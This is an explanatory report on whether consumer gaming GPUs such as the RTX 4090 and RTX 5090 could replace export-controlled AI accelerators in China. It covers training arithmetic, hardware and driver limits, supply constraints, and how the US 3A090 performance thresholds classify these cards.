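# Consumer gaming GPUs as a source of AI training compute under export controls

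## The question and the concepts it needs

Gaming cards are graphics cards sold to consumers, mostly for playing video games. The fastest, such as NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, contain the same kind of arithmetic units as data-centre accelerators like NVIDIA's H100, the processors companies use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. In October 2022 the US government began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it tightened the rules, but gaming cards stayed largely exempt. If someone bought or diverted enough gaming cards, could those cards replace the data-centre accelerators that US rules keep from China?

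On price alone, gaming GPUs look attractive for AI training. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a pre-GPT-5 study by the think tank IAPS, estimated that a high-end gaming card costs less than a tenth as much as a data-centre accelerator and offers three to six times the theoretical speed per dollar. China also has reason to want more computing power, or compute. In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States hosted about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15%.

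Besides gaming cards, Chinese developers can buy Chinese chips, rent accelerators in foreign data centres, or buy smuggled ones. IAPS expected the appeal of gaming cards to depend largely on how good and how plentiful Chinese chips become.

### Training and the arithmetic behind it

A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. When training starts, their values are more or less random. The computer runs a batch of text through the model, compares the model's prediction for each next word with the actual next word, and calculates how to change each parameter slightly to reduce the error. It makes all those changes at once, then repeats the process with new batches many thousands of times.

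Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication, which NVIDIA describes as "multiplying and summing large grids of numbers". The size of a job is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is one multiplication or addition on numbers with a fractional part. Multiplying a grid of m rows and k columns by a grid of k rows and n columns takes about 2 × m × k × n FLOP, because each of the m × n entries in the result is a sum of k products. For two square grids with 4,096 rows each, the total is 137 billion FLOP. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and an H100 peaks at about 990 trillion FLOP/s on the 16-bit numbers common in training. At that rate, it could finish the multiplication in about 0.14 milliseconds. Both the H100 and the RTX 5090 multiply matrices using Tensor Cores, units that multiply small matrices in one instruction instead of handling the numbers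 one at a time.

No single chip is fast enough to train a large model. In its technical paper on the H100, NVIDIA gives the example of Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model with 530 billion parameters, which took eight weeks to train on 2,048 A100s (the H100's predecessor). One A100 would have needed about 314 years. The model also would not have fitted on one chip. At two bytes each, its parameters alone take up 1,060 gigabytes, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and an RTX 5090 has 32, and training has to store much more than the parameters. Engineers therefore split the job, giving some chips different batches of text and others different slices of the same model. The chips then have to keep exchanging results.

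A chip's speed also depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 different patterns, eight bits allow 256, and four bits only 16. Using fewer bits makes numbers less precise, but going from 16 bits to 8 on the H100 halves the storage and doubles the speed, according to NVIDIA (2022). Training in 16 bits was the norm for years, but major laboratories now widely use 8-bit formats for training, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI. NVIDIA promotes its 4-bit format mainly for inference, which means running a trained model.

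Most comparisons leave out the precision at which a chip adds up its results, which matters a lot for gaming cards. A Tensor Core multiplies pairs of low-precision numbers and adds the products to a running total, which it can keep in 16 or 32 bits. A 16-bit total loses accuracy in long sums. In the common 16-bit format FP16, the numbers just above 2,048 go up in steps of two, so adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, even when repeated a thousand times. Training involves sums of thousands of products, so engineers normally keep the totals in 32 bits.

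A chip reaches its peak speed only while data arrive fast enough. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data move between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units, and NVIDIA lists 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100. Dividing the peak speed by the bandwidth gives about 295 FLOP per byte, and the Tensor Cores are partly idle when a step does fewer operations than that on each byte they fetch. Large matrix multiplications exceed this ratio, and the 4,096-row example performs about 1,365 FLOP per byte. Other steps in training do only a few operations on each number, so memory bandwidth limits their speed.

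The interconnect is the set of links that carry data between chips. Inside a server, H100s can use NVIDIA's NVLink, which carries 900 gigabytes per second counting both directions, or PCIe, the standard slot in desktop computers, which carries 128. A model with 10 billion parameters produces about 20 gigabytes of results, stored as 16-bit numbers, at each training step. Sending them one way, at half those rates, takes a chip about 0.04 seconds over NVLink and 0.31 seconds over PCIe. Engineers can hide some, and sometimes all, of this delay by computing and sending at the same time.

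Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real run achieves once this waiting is counted. If a card with a peak of 209.5 trillion FLOP/s averages 84 trillion useful FLOP/s (an invented figure), its utilisation is 40%.

### Export rules, and three ways to get a card

An export control is a rule against sending certain goods, software or know-how to certain places or people without the government's permission, called a licence. In the United States, exporters apply for licences to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, which can grant them, attach conditions or refuse. A licence exception allows a whole class of exports without individual licences, provided the exporter meets its conditions. When IAPS wrote, high-end gaming cards above certain speed thresholds needed a licence for China but qualified for an exception because their makers do not design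 or market them for data centres. The cards remained controlled, and BIS could withhold the exception from a particular model. IAPS urged it to do so for any future card well suited to large AI jobs.

Gaming cards can reach Chinese users in several ways that are easy to confuse. The simplest is a legal sale, in which a distributor exports a model that the rules allow and someone in Shenzhen buys it to play games.

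Legal purchase followed by AI use begins with the same transaction, but the buyer then puts the card in a server and trains or runs models on it. Doing this in a data centre breaks NVIDIA's licence for the driver, the software that operates the card. That licence is a private contract between NVIDIA and the user, so breaking it is not in itself an export offence. Export law can still apply if the exporter knew the card was going to a blacklisted company or a forbidden use.

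Illegal diversion is the movement of hardware from its declared buyer, place or use to a restricted one. For example, a company in Malaysia might receive a server and send it on to China without the required licence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that the AI compute diverted to China by the end of 2025 was equal to 660,000 H100s at the median, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The cases it lists involve data-centre accelerators such as the A100, H100 and B200, not gaming cards. It also notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China. An advertisement on a Chinese marketplace is therefore weak evidence of how the goods got there.

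These distinctions matter for evidence and policy, although they don't affect the total amount of compute in China, since a legally bought card computes just as fast as a smuggled one. A photograph of permitted cards in a Chinese server rack is evidence of AI use, not of smuggling. Better policing could reduce diversion, but it would not affect AI use of cards that anyone may lawfully buy. Addressing that use would require BIS to change the rules or manufacturers to change the cards.

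### The H100-equivalent

Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. "Dense" means without sparsity, a feature that doubles the peak rate when the matrices contain zeros in a suitable pattern. Ordinary training doesn't use sparsity, but NVIDIA's headline figures often include it. The H100's product page lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. According to a footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet, the rate without sparsity is half that, or 1,979 trillion.

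According to NVIDIA's architecture paper, the RTX 5090's dense rate with 32-bit running totals is half its rate with 16-bit totals. The 2022 technical paper lists the same peak rate for the H100 at both widths. The table compares the RTX 5090 with the SXM, the fastest version of the H100.

| Dense peak, trillion operations per second | RTX 5090 | H100 | RTX 5090 in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit inputs, 16-bit totals | 838 | 1,979 | 0.42 |
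| 8-bit inputs, 32-bit totals | 419 | 1,979 | 0.21 |
| 16-bit inputs, 16-bit totals | 419 | 990 | 0.42 |
| 16-bit inputs, 32-bit totals | 209.5 | 990 | 0.21 |

So an RTX 5090 is 0.42 of an H100 by the highest dense 8-bit rate and 0.21 by the rate usual in training. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) counted H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed, whereas Epoch AI now counts them by 8-bit speed. Epoch AI argues that the choice rarely matters, because halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed on every chip. That seems right for data-centre accelerators, and the table shows that it also holds for the RTX 5090 as long as the totals keep the same width. But an "8-bit" or "16-bit" label doesn't specify the width of the total, which alone changes a gaming card's H100-equivalent by a factor of two.

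To match Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute, a buyer would need about 1.6 million RTX 5090s using the higher ratio, or about 3.1 million using the lower one. The lower ratio is the better default for questions about training. The higher one is useful mainly for comparison with published totals that use peak 8-bit speed.

Advertised figures can mislead by much more than this. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists 3,352 "AI TOPS" (trillions of operations per second) for the card, counting 4-bit operations with sparsity. Comparing that figure with the H100's dense 8-bit rate would make the card appear to be worth 1.7 H100s, but the H100's Tensor Cores have no 4-bit mode. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* compared the RTX 5090 with the previous generation's RTX 4090 on a like-for-like basis and found it only 27% faster at 8-bit operations.

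### The chain of estimation

Whether gaming cards could do the job of the missing accelerators comes down to one multiplication and one comparison:

speed per card × cards obtained × utilisation in the cluster × length of the run, against the FLOP that the training run needs.

The speed per card comes from the makers' specifications. The number of cards depends on production, the export rules, and how much buying or smuggling goes unnoticed. Utilisation depends on memory, interconnect and engineering skill, and datasheets don't list it. The size of the training run depends on the goal, since reproducing an older model takes far less compute than keeping up with a frontier training run, meaning one about as large as any being done at the time.

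Megatron-Turing NLG, for example, was trained in eight weeks on 2,048 A100s, each with a dense 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s. The RTX 5090's peak is 209.5 trillion with 32-bit accumulation, so about 3,050 of them would have the same combined peak. They would finish in the same time if they ran at the same fraction of that peak. At half that fraction, the job would take 6,100 cards. Both numbers are small, but the training run was also small by 2026 standards.

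One easy mistake is to measure speed and utilisation against different peaks. The card in the earlier example does 84 trillion useful FLOP/s, which is 40% of its 16-bit training peak of 209.5 trillion but only 10% of the 838 trillion in the table's first row. Multiplying 838 trillion by 40% overstates the card's output fourfold, and multiplying 209.5 trillion by 10% understates it by the same factor.

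A single training run can use only the cards that somebody has collected, housed, powered and wired together. It is therefore also a mistake to treat every card in the country as part of one machine, even though a million cards spread over gaming PCs, university laboratories and small rental firms may add up to many H100-equivalents.

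## What gaming and data-centre chips share, and where they differ

An RTX 5090 does about a fifth as much training arithmetic per second as an H100. Part of the gap is physical, because the card has smaller arithmetic units and slower memory, which new software can't change. The rest exists because NVIDIA restricts the die to less than it can do. NVIDIA could lift that restriction, so a forecast of what gaming cards could contribute needs to separate the physical limits from the ones NVIDIA imposes.

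### From pixels to neural networks

To draw one frame of a game, a graphics chip works out where each corner of each object falls on the screen and what colour each pixel should be. Moving a point means multiplying its coordinates by a grid of numbers, usually four by four, which takes 16 multiplications and 12 additions. A 4K screen has 8.3 million pixels, so at 60 frames per second the chip colours about 500 million pixels every second. Most of these calculations don't depend on each other, so thousands of simple arithmetic units working in parallel do the job better than a few fast ones. The matrix multiplications in a neural network suit the same hardware for the same reason.

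Early graphics chips could do little besides graphics. NVIDIA's history of shaders, the small programs that calculate light and colour, begins with chips whose operations developers could configure but not program. The GeForce 3 made some of those operations programmable in the early 2000s, and by 2006 a single pool of general arithmetic units handled several types of shader. That year NVIDIA also introduced CUDA, a platform for writing ordinary programs that run on its graphics chips, so researchers no longer had to express their calculations as graphics operations.

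In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used CUDA to train AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, on two GeForce GTX 580 gaming cards. Training took five to six days, and AlexNet won that year's ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so they put half of it on each card and let the cards exchange results only at certain layers. Today's large AI models have to be split across many more gaming cards for the same reason.

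NVIDIA first put Tensor Cores in the V100, a data-centre accelerator, and added them to gaming cards in 2018. Games use them for DLSS, a feature in which a neural network fills in pixels or whole frames that the card has not drawn. The latest version uses transformers, the type of network behind language models, and NVIDIA expects that in the future "all gaming will use AI technology for rendering". Because games now need Tensor Cores, a chipmaker can't separate the two markets by leaving them out of gaming cards.

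Sharing a design also spreads its cost, because NVIDIA can develop a Tensor Core, a compiler or a number format once and earn money from it in both markets. Its gaming Blackwell chips, for instance, support the same system for 8-bit arithmetic as its data-centre Blackwell chips.

CUDA runs on both gaming and data-centre chips, though moving between them takes some work. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tsinghua University project that trained a two-billion-parameter language model on RTX 5090s. The team used Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training large models, including its built-in support for 8-bit training, but had to tune it for cards with little memory and slow links. Their 8-bit method also differs slightly from the one DeepSeek used on accelerators of the H100's generation, because the RTX 5090 accepts only powers of two as the scaling factors that keep small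 numbers in range.

### One die, several products

NVIDIA gives each die a code name and often sells the same die under several product names. The RTX 4090 uses the AD102 die. The L40S, a server card, appears to use it too, because ServeTheHome lists 76.3 billion transistors and an area of 608.44 square millimetres for the L40S, and NVIDIA lists 76.3 billion and 608.5 square millimetres for AD102. The larger GB202 is in both the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000, a card for professional workstations. GA102, from the generation before AD102, went into the RTX 3080 and 3090 for gamers, the RTX A6000 for workstations and the A40 for servers.

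These products differ partly in how much of the die is enabled. A GB202 has 192 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), identical blocks that each contain four Tensor Cores and other arithmetic units. According to Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*, the RTX PRO 6000 has 188 SMs enabled, the most of any GB202 product so far, while the RTX 5090 has 170.

Makers usually disable parts of a die because of manufacturing defects. Suppose a factory's silicon has an average of one defect per 10 cm² (an invented figure), scattered at random. The share of dies with no defect is then e^−(area × defect density), which for a 7.5 cm² GB202 is e^−0.75, or 47%. Throwing away the other 53% would be very expensive. If a defect falls inside one SM, the maker can switch that SM off and sell the die as a slightly slower product. Makers sometimes also disable working units when demand for the cheaper card exceeds the supply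 of faulty dies.

The H100 also uses a partly disabled die, the GH100, which NVIDIA does not sell to gamers. The full GH100 has 144 SMs and room for six stacks of memory, and the fastest H100 uses 132 SMs and five stacks. Each SM has four Tensor Cores and 128 ordinary arithmetic units, like those in the gaming chips. But only two of the H100's 66 pairs of SMs can run graphics programs, whereas GB202 has ray-tracing and texture units throughout. The B200, from the generation after the H100, joins two very large dies into one processor. At a chip conference, NVIDIA (2025) described the gaming version of Blackwell as the "same architecture, optimized for neural rendering", but GB202 is a different die from those in the B200.

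### The specifications

Speeds in the table are in trillions of operations per second, and link bandwidth is the total for both directions. The dense rows apply to training, and the sparse row gives the advertised figures.

| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | L40S | H100 SXM | H200 SXM | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | AD102 | GB202 | AD102 | GH100 | GH100 | two joined dies |
| Die area, mm² | 608.5 | 750 | 608 | 814 | 814 | each near the 858 limit |
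| 16-bit speed, dense | 165 | 210 | 362 | 990 | 990 | about 2,250 |
| 8-bit speed, dense | 330 | 419 | 733 | 1,979 | 1,979 | about 4,500 |
| 8-bit speed, sparse (headline) | 1,321 | 1,676 | 1,466 | 3,958 | 3,958 | about 9,000 |
| Memory | 24 GB GDDR6X | 32 GB GDDR7 | 48 GB GDDR6 | 80 GB HBM3 | 141 GB HBM3e | 192 GB HBM3e |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.86 | 3.35 | 4.8 | 8 |
| Fastest link, GB/s | 64 (PCIe) | 128 (PCIe) | 64 (PCIe) | 900 (NVLink) | 900 (NVLink) | 1,800 (NVLink) |
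| Power, watts | 450 | 575 | 350 | 700 | 700 | about 1,000 |
| Launch price | $1,599 | $1,999 | no list price | no list price | no list price | no list price |

Most of these figures come from NVIDIA documents, including its H200 page and L40S datasheet. The B200 column is less certain. Its memory and link figures come from Lynskey's *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, a set of slides on a personal website. The slides list a dense 4-bit speed of about 9,000 trillion operations per second, and the 8-bit and 16-bit entries are calculated from it on the assumption that speed halves each time the number of bits doubles.

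The gaming cards' dense figures assume 32-bit running totals, while their headline figures assume 16-bit totals and sparsity. An RTX 5090's advertised 8-bit speed is therefore four times its training rate, whereas an H100's is only twice its training rate. NVIDIA's documents disagree about the RTX 4090. For dense 8-bit work with 32-bit totals, NVIDIA's paper on the card's generation gives 660.6 trillion operations per second, but its later Blackwell paper gives 330.3 trillion. The later figure fits the card's other specifications, while the earlier one would make the RTX 4090 faster at this work than its successor.

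Even the H100's figure needs a small qualification. Luo and colleagues point out that accelerators of its generation keep only about 22 effective bits in their nominally 32-bit totals when the inputs are 8-bit.

The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs* gives the launch price of the RTX 5090. NVIDIA doesn't publish list prices for its accelerators, which companies mostly buy inside complete servers. IAPS's study puts the price of a gaming card at less than a tenth of a data-centre accelerator's. If that gaming card is something like an RTX 4090, the accelerator cost more than $16,000.

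### What the silicon lacks

An H100 can do more training operations per second than an RTX 5090, even though it has fewer Tensor Cores (528 against 680). Each of its Tensor Cores is much larger and does about six times as many of these operations per second as one in the RTX 5090. Part of that gap exists because NVIDIA limits the RTX 5090's rate. The RTX PRO 6000 uses the same GB202 die at its full rate, and an H100 Tensor Core is still almost three times as fast as one of its cores. The H100 also has far more hardware for 64-bit arithmetic and can do 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second, against 1.6 trillion for the RTX 5090. Physicists and climate modellers use that extra precision, which AI training doesn't need.

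Memory is the next physical difference. Bandwidth is the number of data wires times the speed of each wire, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. The RTX 5090 has 512 wires running at 28 gigabits per second, which gives 1,792 gigabytes per second. The H100 has ten times as many wires, 5,120, and reaches 3,350 gigabytes per second with each wire running at only about 5.2 gigabits per second. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) makes so many wires possible by stacking memory dies and placing the stacks right beside the processor.

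An ordinary circuit board can't carry thousands of wires that close together. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*, the H100 and its memory therefore sit on an interposer, a slab with very fine wiring, using a process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC calls CoWoS. The industry calls this advanced packaging, and nobody can add it to a finished gaming card. Advanced packaging also lets a maker join two dies so closely that they act as one chip, as in the B200, where the link between the dies carries 10 terabytes per second.

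Gaming cards' smaller, slower memory is less of a handicap because their arithmetic is slower too. An RTX 5090 has more than half of an H100's memory bandwidth but about a fifth of its arithmetic speed, so it needs only 117 operations per byte to stay busy, compared with about 295 for the H100. Steps that leave an H100 waiting for data may therefore keep a gaming card fully occupied. Matching one H100's peak takes 4.7 RTX 5090s, which together hold about 150 gigabytes against the H100's 80. But this memory is split into 32-gigabyte pieces, so engineers must cut a large model into more parts and the cards must exchange more data.

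None of the AD102 and GB202 products described here has NVLink, including the L40S and the RTX PRO 6000, which NVIDIA sells to businesses at much higher prices. Cards on these dies have to communicate through PCIe, at a seventh of the H100's NVLink rate for the RTX 5090 and a fourteenth for the RTX 4090. The dies probably have no circuits for NVLink, in which case no driver can restore it. If NVIDIA had only disabled it to protect accelerator sales, it would probably have enabled it on the more expensive cards.

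The cooler and the shape of the card are also physical differences, but they are much easier to change. Gaming cards have large fans and are designed for roomy cases. A server card like the L40, the L40S's predecessor, is two slots wide and has no fan, so it relies on the server to push air through it. IAPS cites news reports of Chinese workshops that rebuild gaming cards into shapes better suited to servers.

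Heat remains a problem whatever the card's shape. At peak speed, an RTX 5090 uses nearly four times as much electricity per training operation as an H100, partly because its chip is run at high power. NVIDIA makes a version of the RTX PRO 6000 that draws 300 watts instead of 600, and its listed peak speed is only 13% lower. An operator who limited the power of gaming cards in a similar way might lose proportionally less speed than power, although listed peaks assume clock speeds that a card may not hold under constant load.

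### What NVIDIA holds back

The largest deliberate limit is the halved Tensor Core rate with 32-bit totals. The RTX PRO 6000 and the RTX 5090 contain the same die. Dividing each card's 16-bit training speed by its number of Tensor Cores and its clock speed gives 256 operations per core per clock cycle for the RTX PRO 6000 and 128 for the RTX 5090. With 16-bit totals, both cards reach 256. The RTX 5090's hardware is evidently capable of the full rate, and Luo and colleagues describe its Tensor Cores as "artificially limited".

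This limit predates US export controls on AI chips by four years. The RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card from the 2018 generation, ran at 113.8 trillion operations per second with 16-bit totals and 56.9 trillion with 32-bit totals. The RTX 3090 shows the same halving, while the RTX A6000, built on the same die, runs at full speed with either width. The limit mostly affects people who buy gaming cards for training. It probably has little effect on games, because they run trained networks rather than train them, and 16-bit totals are often precise enough for that.

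NVIDIA seems to have applied the same limit to a server card and then removed it. Its L40 and L40S have the same number of Tensor Cores and almost the same speed on ordinary arithmetic, but NVIDIA lists 181 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second for the L40 and 362 trillion for the L40S. The L40S can draw 50 watts more, which isn't enough to explain the doubling. The simplest explanation is that NVIDIA removed the limit and sold the same die as a new product.

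Users do not appear to have the same option. The Tsinghua group closely examined which of the RTX 5090's restrictions were imposed by software, and it still measured its results against the halved peak.

Memory size is also partly a commercial choice. NVIDIA gives the RTX 5090 32 gigabytes and the RTX PRO 6000 96 gigabytes, though their memory connections are equally wide. Among cards that use the AD102 die, the RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes and the workstation and server cards have 48. Adding memory means replacing or adding chips on the board, which is harder than changing a setting but much easier than redesigning a die.

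NVIDIA's driver imposes other restrictions. PCIe allows two devices in a server to pass data directly to each other, but the driver blocks this on gaming cards, so the data must go through the server's main memory. Because the data are transferred twice, one-way transfers reach at most about 32 gigabytes per second on a link that could carry 64. Luo and colleagues found that the hardware can transfer data directly, and that the driver also blocks direct exchange between a gaming card and a network adapter. Removing both restrictions would bring a card's transfer speed closer to the limit of its PCIe slot, but would not raise that limit.

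The driver licence goes further by banning data-centre use. The cards work equally well in a data centre, so the ban affects only people who care how NVIDIA reacts. Large cloud companies do care, because they depend on NVIDIA for accelerators and support. Luo and colleagues blame the licence for the lack of a widely available public rental market for RTX 5090s, so they estimated an hourly price by spreading the cost of their own hardware and electricity over five years. They add that some private providers confirmed similar rental prices, which suggests that the cards are being rented privately.

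A user who breaks the licence may also have trouble getting repairs and technical help. IAPS wanted makers to add to these difficulties by voiding warranties and refusing software updates when they suspect that gaming cards are running in data centres in China or other countries of concern. This would be a nuisance for a large project, which might have to keep spare cards and maintain its own software, but it would hardly be decisive. A laboratory that already can't buy accelerators from NVIDIA has little to lose by damaging its relationship with the company, and IAPS itself judged the problems of drivers, card shape and support "likely manageable" with enough engineering.

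### Supply: two bottlenecks avoided, two shared

The supply of HBM and advanced packaging has limited how many AI accelerators the industry can build, but gaming cards need neither. Their memory chips sit on an ordinary circuit board around an ordinary package, so a shortage of CoWoS packaging capacity does not stop NVIDIA from making more RTX 5090s.

TSMC makes NVIDIA's AD102, GB202 and GH100 dies on the same customised process, 4N, and they compete for the same wafers, the discs of silicon on which a factory prints dies. By the usual approximation, a 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 70 complete GB202 dies or 63 GH100 dies. If every die were good enough to sell, the wafer would yield 70 RTX 5090s with a combined training peak of about 15,000 trillion FLOP/s, or 63 H100s with about 62,000 trillion. At ten times the price of the gaming cards, the H100s would also bring in nine times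 as much money, though some of that pays for their memory and packaging.

When wafers are scarce, NVIDIA has good reason to make accelerators first. But it also needs memory and packaging to make them. When those run short, gaming cards are one of the better uses for the leftover wafers, so the shortage could increase the supply of gaming cards.

Graphics memory is the other shared input. One RTX PRO 6000 uses as much GDDR7 as three RTX 5090s, and it sells for far more than a gaming card. Gaming cards don't use HBM, but demand for it can still reduce their memory supply. Both kinds of memory are types of DRAM, and the main makers of graphics memory (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron) also make HBM, so spending on HBM can draw factory capacity away from graphics memory.

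### Whether the gap will keep growing

IAPS argued that data-centre accelerators were improving faster than gaming cards, and estimated that they would train large models about three times as fast in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. The gap in peak speed has grown more steeply. In 16-bit training arithmetic, the A100 was 4.4 times as fast as the RTX 3090, the H100 is 6.0 times as fast as the RTX 4090, and the B200 is about 10.7 times as fast as the RTX 5090. Across the same pairs, the accelerators' advantage in memory bandwidth rose from 2.1 to 3.3 to 4.5 times. Real training speed depends on more than these peak figures, so they don't refute the IAPS estimate, but they suggest it may understate the gap.

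Most of the latest jump in the data-centre chips' lead comes from packaging, since a B200 has two dies and an RTX 5090 has one. Per die, the B200 leads by a factor of about 5.4, slightly less than the H100's lead over the RTX 4090, so the Tensor Cores in gaming cards have roughly kept pace. Accelerator makers have learned to build processors larger than a single die, but doing the same for a $2,000 graphics card would be expensive.

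Makers also have a motive to keep the gap wide, because a company that gets by with gaming cards doesn't buy accelerators. IAPS expected makers to continue making gaming cards less useful for large AI jobs. But games need more neural-network arithmetic with each generation, so NVIDIA can't severely limit it on gaming cards without making them worse at games.

The gap could also narrow if developers learn to do most of their training in 4 bits. NVIDIA's halving does not apply to 4-bit inputs, and the company lists the RTX 5090 at 1,676 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second with full 32-bit totals. The B200's lead would then fall to about 5.4 times, and the advantage of the H100, which has no 4-bit mode, would also shrink. Luo and colleagues call the RTX 5090 the most practical 4-bit chip available to them, because cost and policy prevent them from using data-centre Blackwell chips.

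IAPS suggested that makers might reconsider their limits on gaming cards if those cards became their only way to earn anything from China's large market for AI chips. NVIDIA would not need to design a new die. Removing the cap on Tensor Cores would double the RTX 5090's peak training speed, and adding memory as well would bring the card close to an RTX PRO 6000. But customers elsewhere would then stop paying extra for the RTX PRO 6000. NVIDIA could protect those sales by offering the faster card only in China, if US rules allowed it.

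## Which gaming cards the export rules control, and where the line could be redrawn

US export rules rate a chip by the fastest matrix arithmetic it can do. The RTX 5090 reaches its top speed when it keeps running totals in 16 bits. NVIDIA caps the card's training speed by slowing it only when it keeps those totals in 32 bits, so the cap doesn't lower its rating. Removing the cap would make the card twice as useful to an AI developer without changing its export status. The rating therefore overstates a gaming card's training performance relative to an H100 by about a factor of two.

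### How entry 3A090 works

The Commerce Control List is BIS's catalogue of goods, software and technology. Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them. A graphics card is a circuit board with a chip on it, so its control status follows from the chip's.

The current test dates from October 2023, when BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. It uses two numbers. The first is Total Processing Performance (TPP), the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each input. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the formula doubles the rate of multiply-accumulate steps because each step is one multiplication and one addition. Datasheets already count both, so an H100 at 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or 15,832.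 Speeds with sparsity don't count. If a chip has several modes, the exporter has to use the one that gives the highest TPP.

Multiplying by the number of bits makes the modes comparable, so most AI chips get the same TPP at 16 bits as at 8.

The second number is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. BIS added it to stop makers from splitting one powerful chip into several small ones that each stay under the TPP limit, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023).

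For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the thresholds are as follows.

| TPP | Performance density | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b |

The rules are much looser for a chip that is neither designed nor marketed for data centres. If its TPP is below 4,800, 3A090 doesn't cover it, whatever its density. If its TPP is 4,800 or above, 3A090 does cover it, but the exporter can use a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules* (2023) lists as new in October 2023. For a shipment to China, the exporter must notify BIS 25 days in advance, and BIS can then require a full licence application. The exception doesn't cover the most powerful data-centre chips, those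 in 3A090.a.

### Five gaming cards and a server card

The RTX 4090 does 660.6 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second with 16-bit accumulation, so its TPP is 660.6 × 8, or about 5,285. This is 10% over the line. The TPP is the same at 16 bits, because the card does half as many operations per second but each is multiplied by 16 instead of 8. The card's performance density is its TPP divided by its die area in square millimetres, 5,285 ÷ 608.5, or 8.7.

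NVIDIA made the RTX 4090D for China. It uses the same AD102 die as the RTX 4090 and has the same peak clock speed, but with 114 streaming multiprocessors enabled instead of 128. This reduces its TPP proportionally to about 4,707, which is 2% below the export-control threshold.

The RTX 5090 has a TPP of 6,704 (838 × 8). Its Chinese version, the RTX 5090D, has the same number of multiprocessors and the same clock speeds, but NVIDIA advertises 2,375 "AI TOPS" for it instead of 3,352. Halving the 2,375 gives the dense 4-bit rate, and multiplying that by four bits gives a TPP of 4,750, 1% under the line.

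| | Dense 8-bit speed, trillion per second | TPP | Performance density | Under 3A090 as a gaming card | Under 3A090 if sold for data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 661 | 5,285 | 8.7 | covered, exception possible | covered |
| RTX 4090D | 588 | 4,707 | 7.7 | not covered | covered |
| RTX 5090 | 838 | 6,704 | 8.9 | covered, exception possible | covered |
| RTX 5090D | 594 | 4,750 | 6.3 | not covered | covered |
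| RTX 5090D V2 | 594 | 4,750 | 6.3 | not covered | covered |

NVIDIA made the RTX 4090D by switching off 11% of the chip, including graphics hardware, so games run slower too. On the RTX 5090D, it seems to have slowed only the Tensor Cores, by 29%, which a gamer would hardly notice.

The last two columns show how much the marketing test matters. The RTX 4090D's density of 7.7 is well above the 5.92 threshold, so the card would fall under 3A090.a if NVIDIA sold it for data centres. NVIDIA makes a server card for China, the L20, on the same die. To stay outside 3A090 entirely, a data-centre chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 needs a density below 3.2, which on a die of 608.5 square millimetres means a TPP below 1,947. The L20's TPP is 1,912. NVIDIA can sell the same die to gamers in China with a TPP of 4,707, and data centres can buy that card too.

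TPP is also a poor measure of the Chinese cards' training performance. The RTX 5090 performs 419 trillion 8-bit operations per second when it keeps running totals in 32 bits, and counting only that mode would give it a TPP of 3,352, far below the line. NVIDIA could therefore make a compliant version by slowing the 4-bit mode and the modes that keep totals in 16 bits, while leaving ordinary 8-bit and 16-bit training at full speed. The advertised figure for the RTX 5090D doesn't show whether NVIDIA did this.

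Entry 3A090 would permit even more. If NVIDIA lifted the training cap on a China-only card and held its TPP at 4,799, the card could do 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second with 32-bit accumulation, 43% more than the RTX 5090 that Americans can buy. NVIDIA might still choose not to sell it for other reasons, such as fear of the next rule.

### How the line moved

That fear would be reasonable, because BIS has already moved the line more than once after NVIDIA designed products to fit it.

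The first rule, of October 2022, controlled a chip only if it had both a speed of at least 4,800 on what is now the TPP scale and the ability to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. The RTX 4090, which went on sale that month, was fast enough, but its PCIe link carries only 64 gigabytes per second, so the rule did not cover it. NVIDIA then used the bandwidth condition to keep selling accelerators in China. It slowed the links of the A100 and H100 without reducing their arithmetic speed, and sold the results as the A800 and H800.

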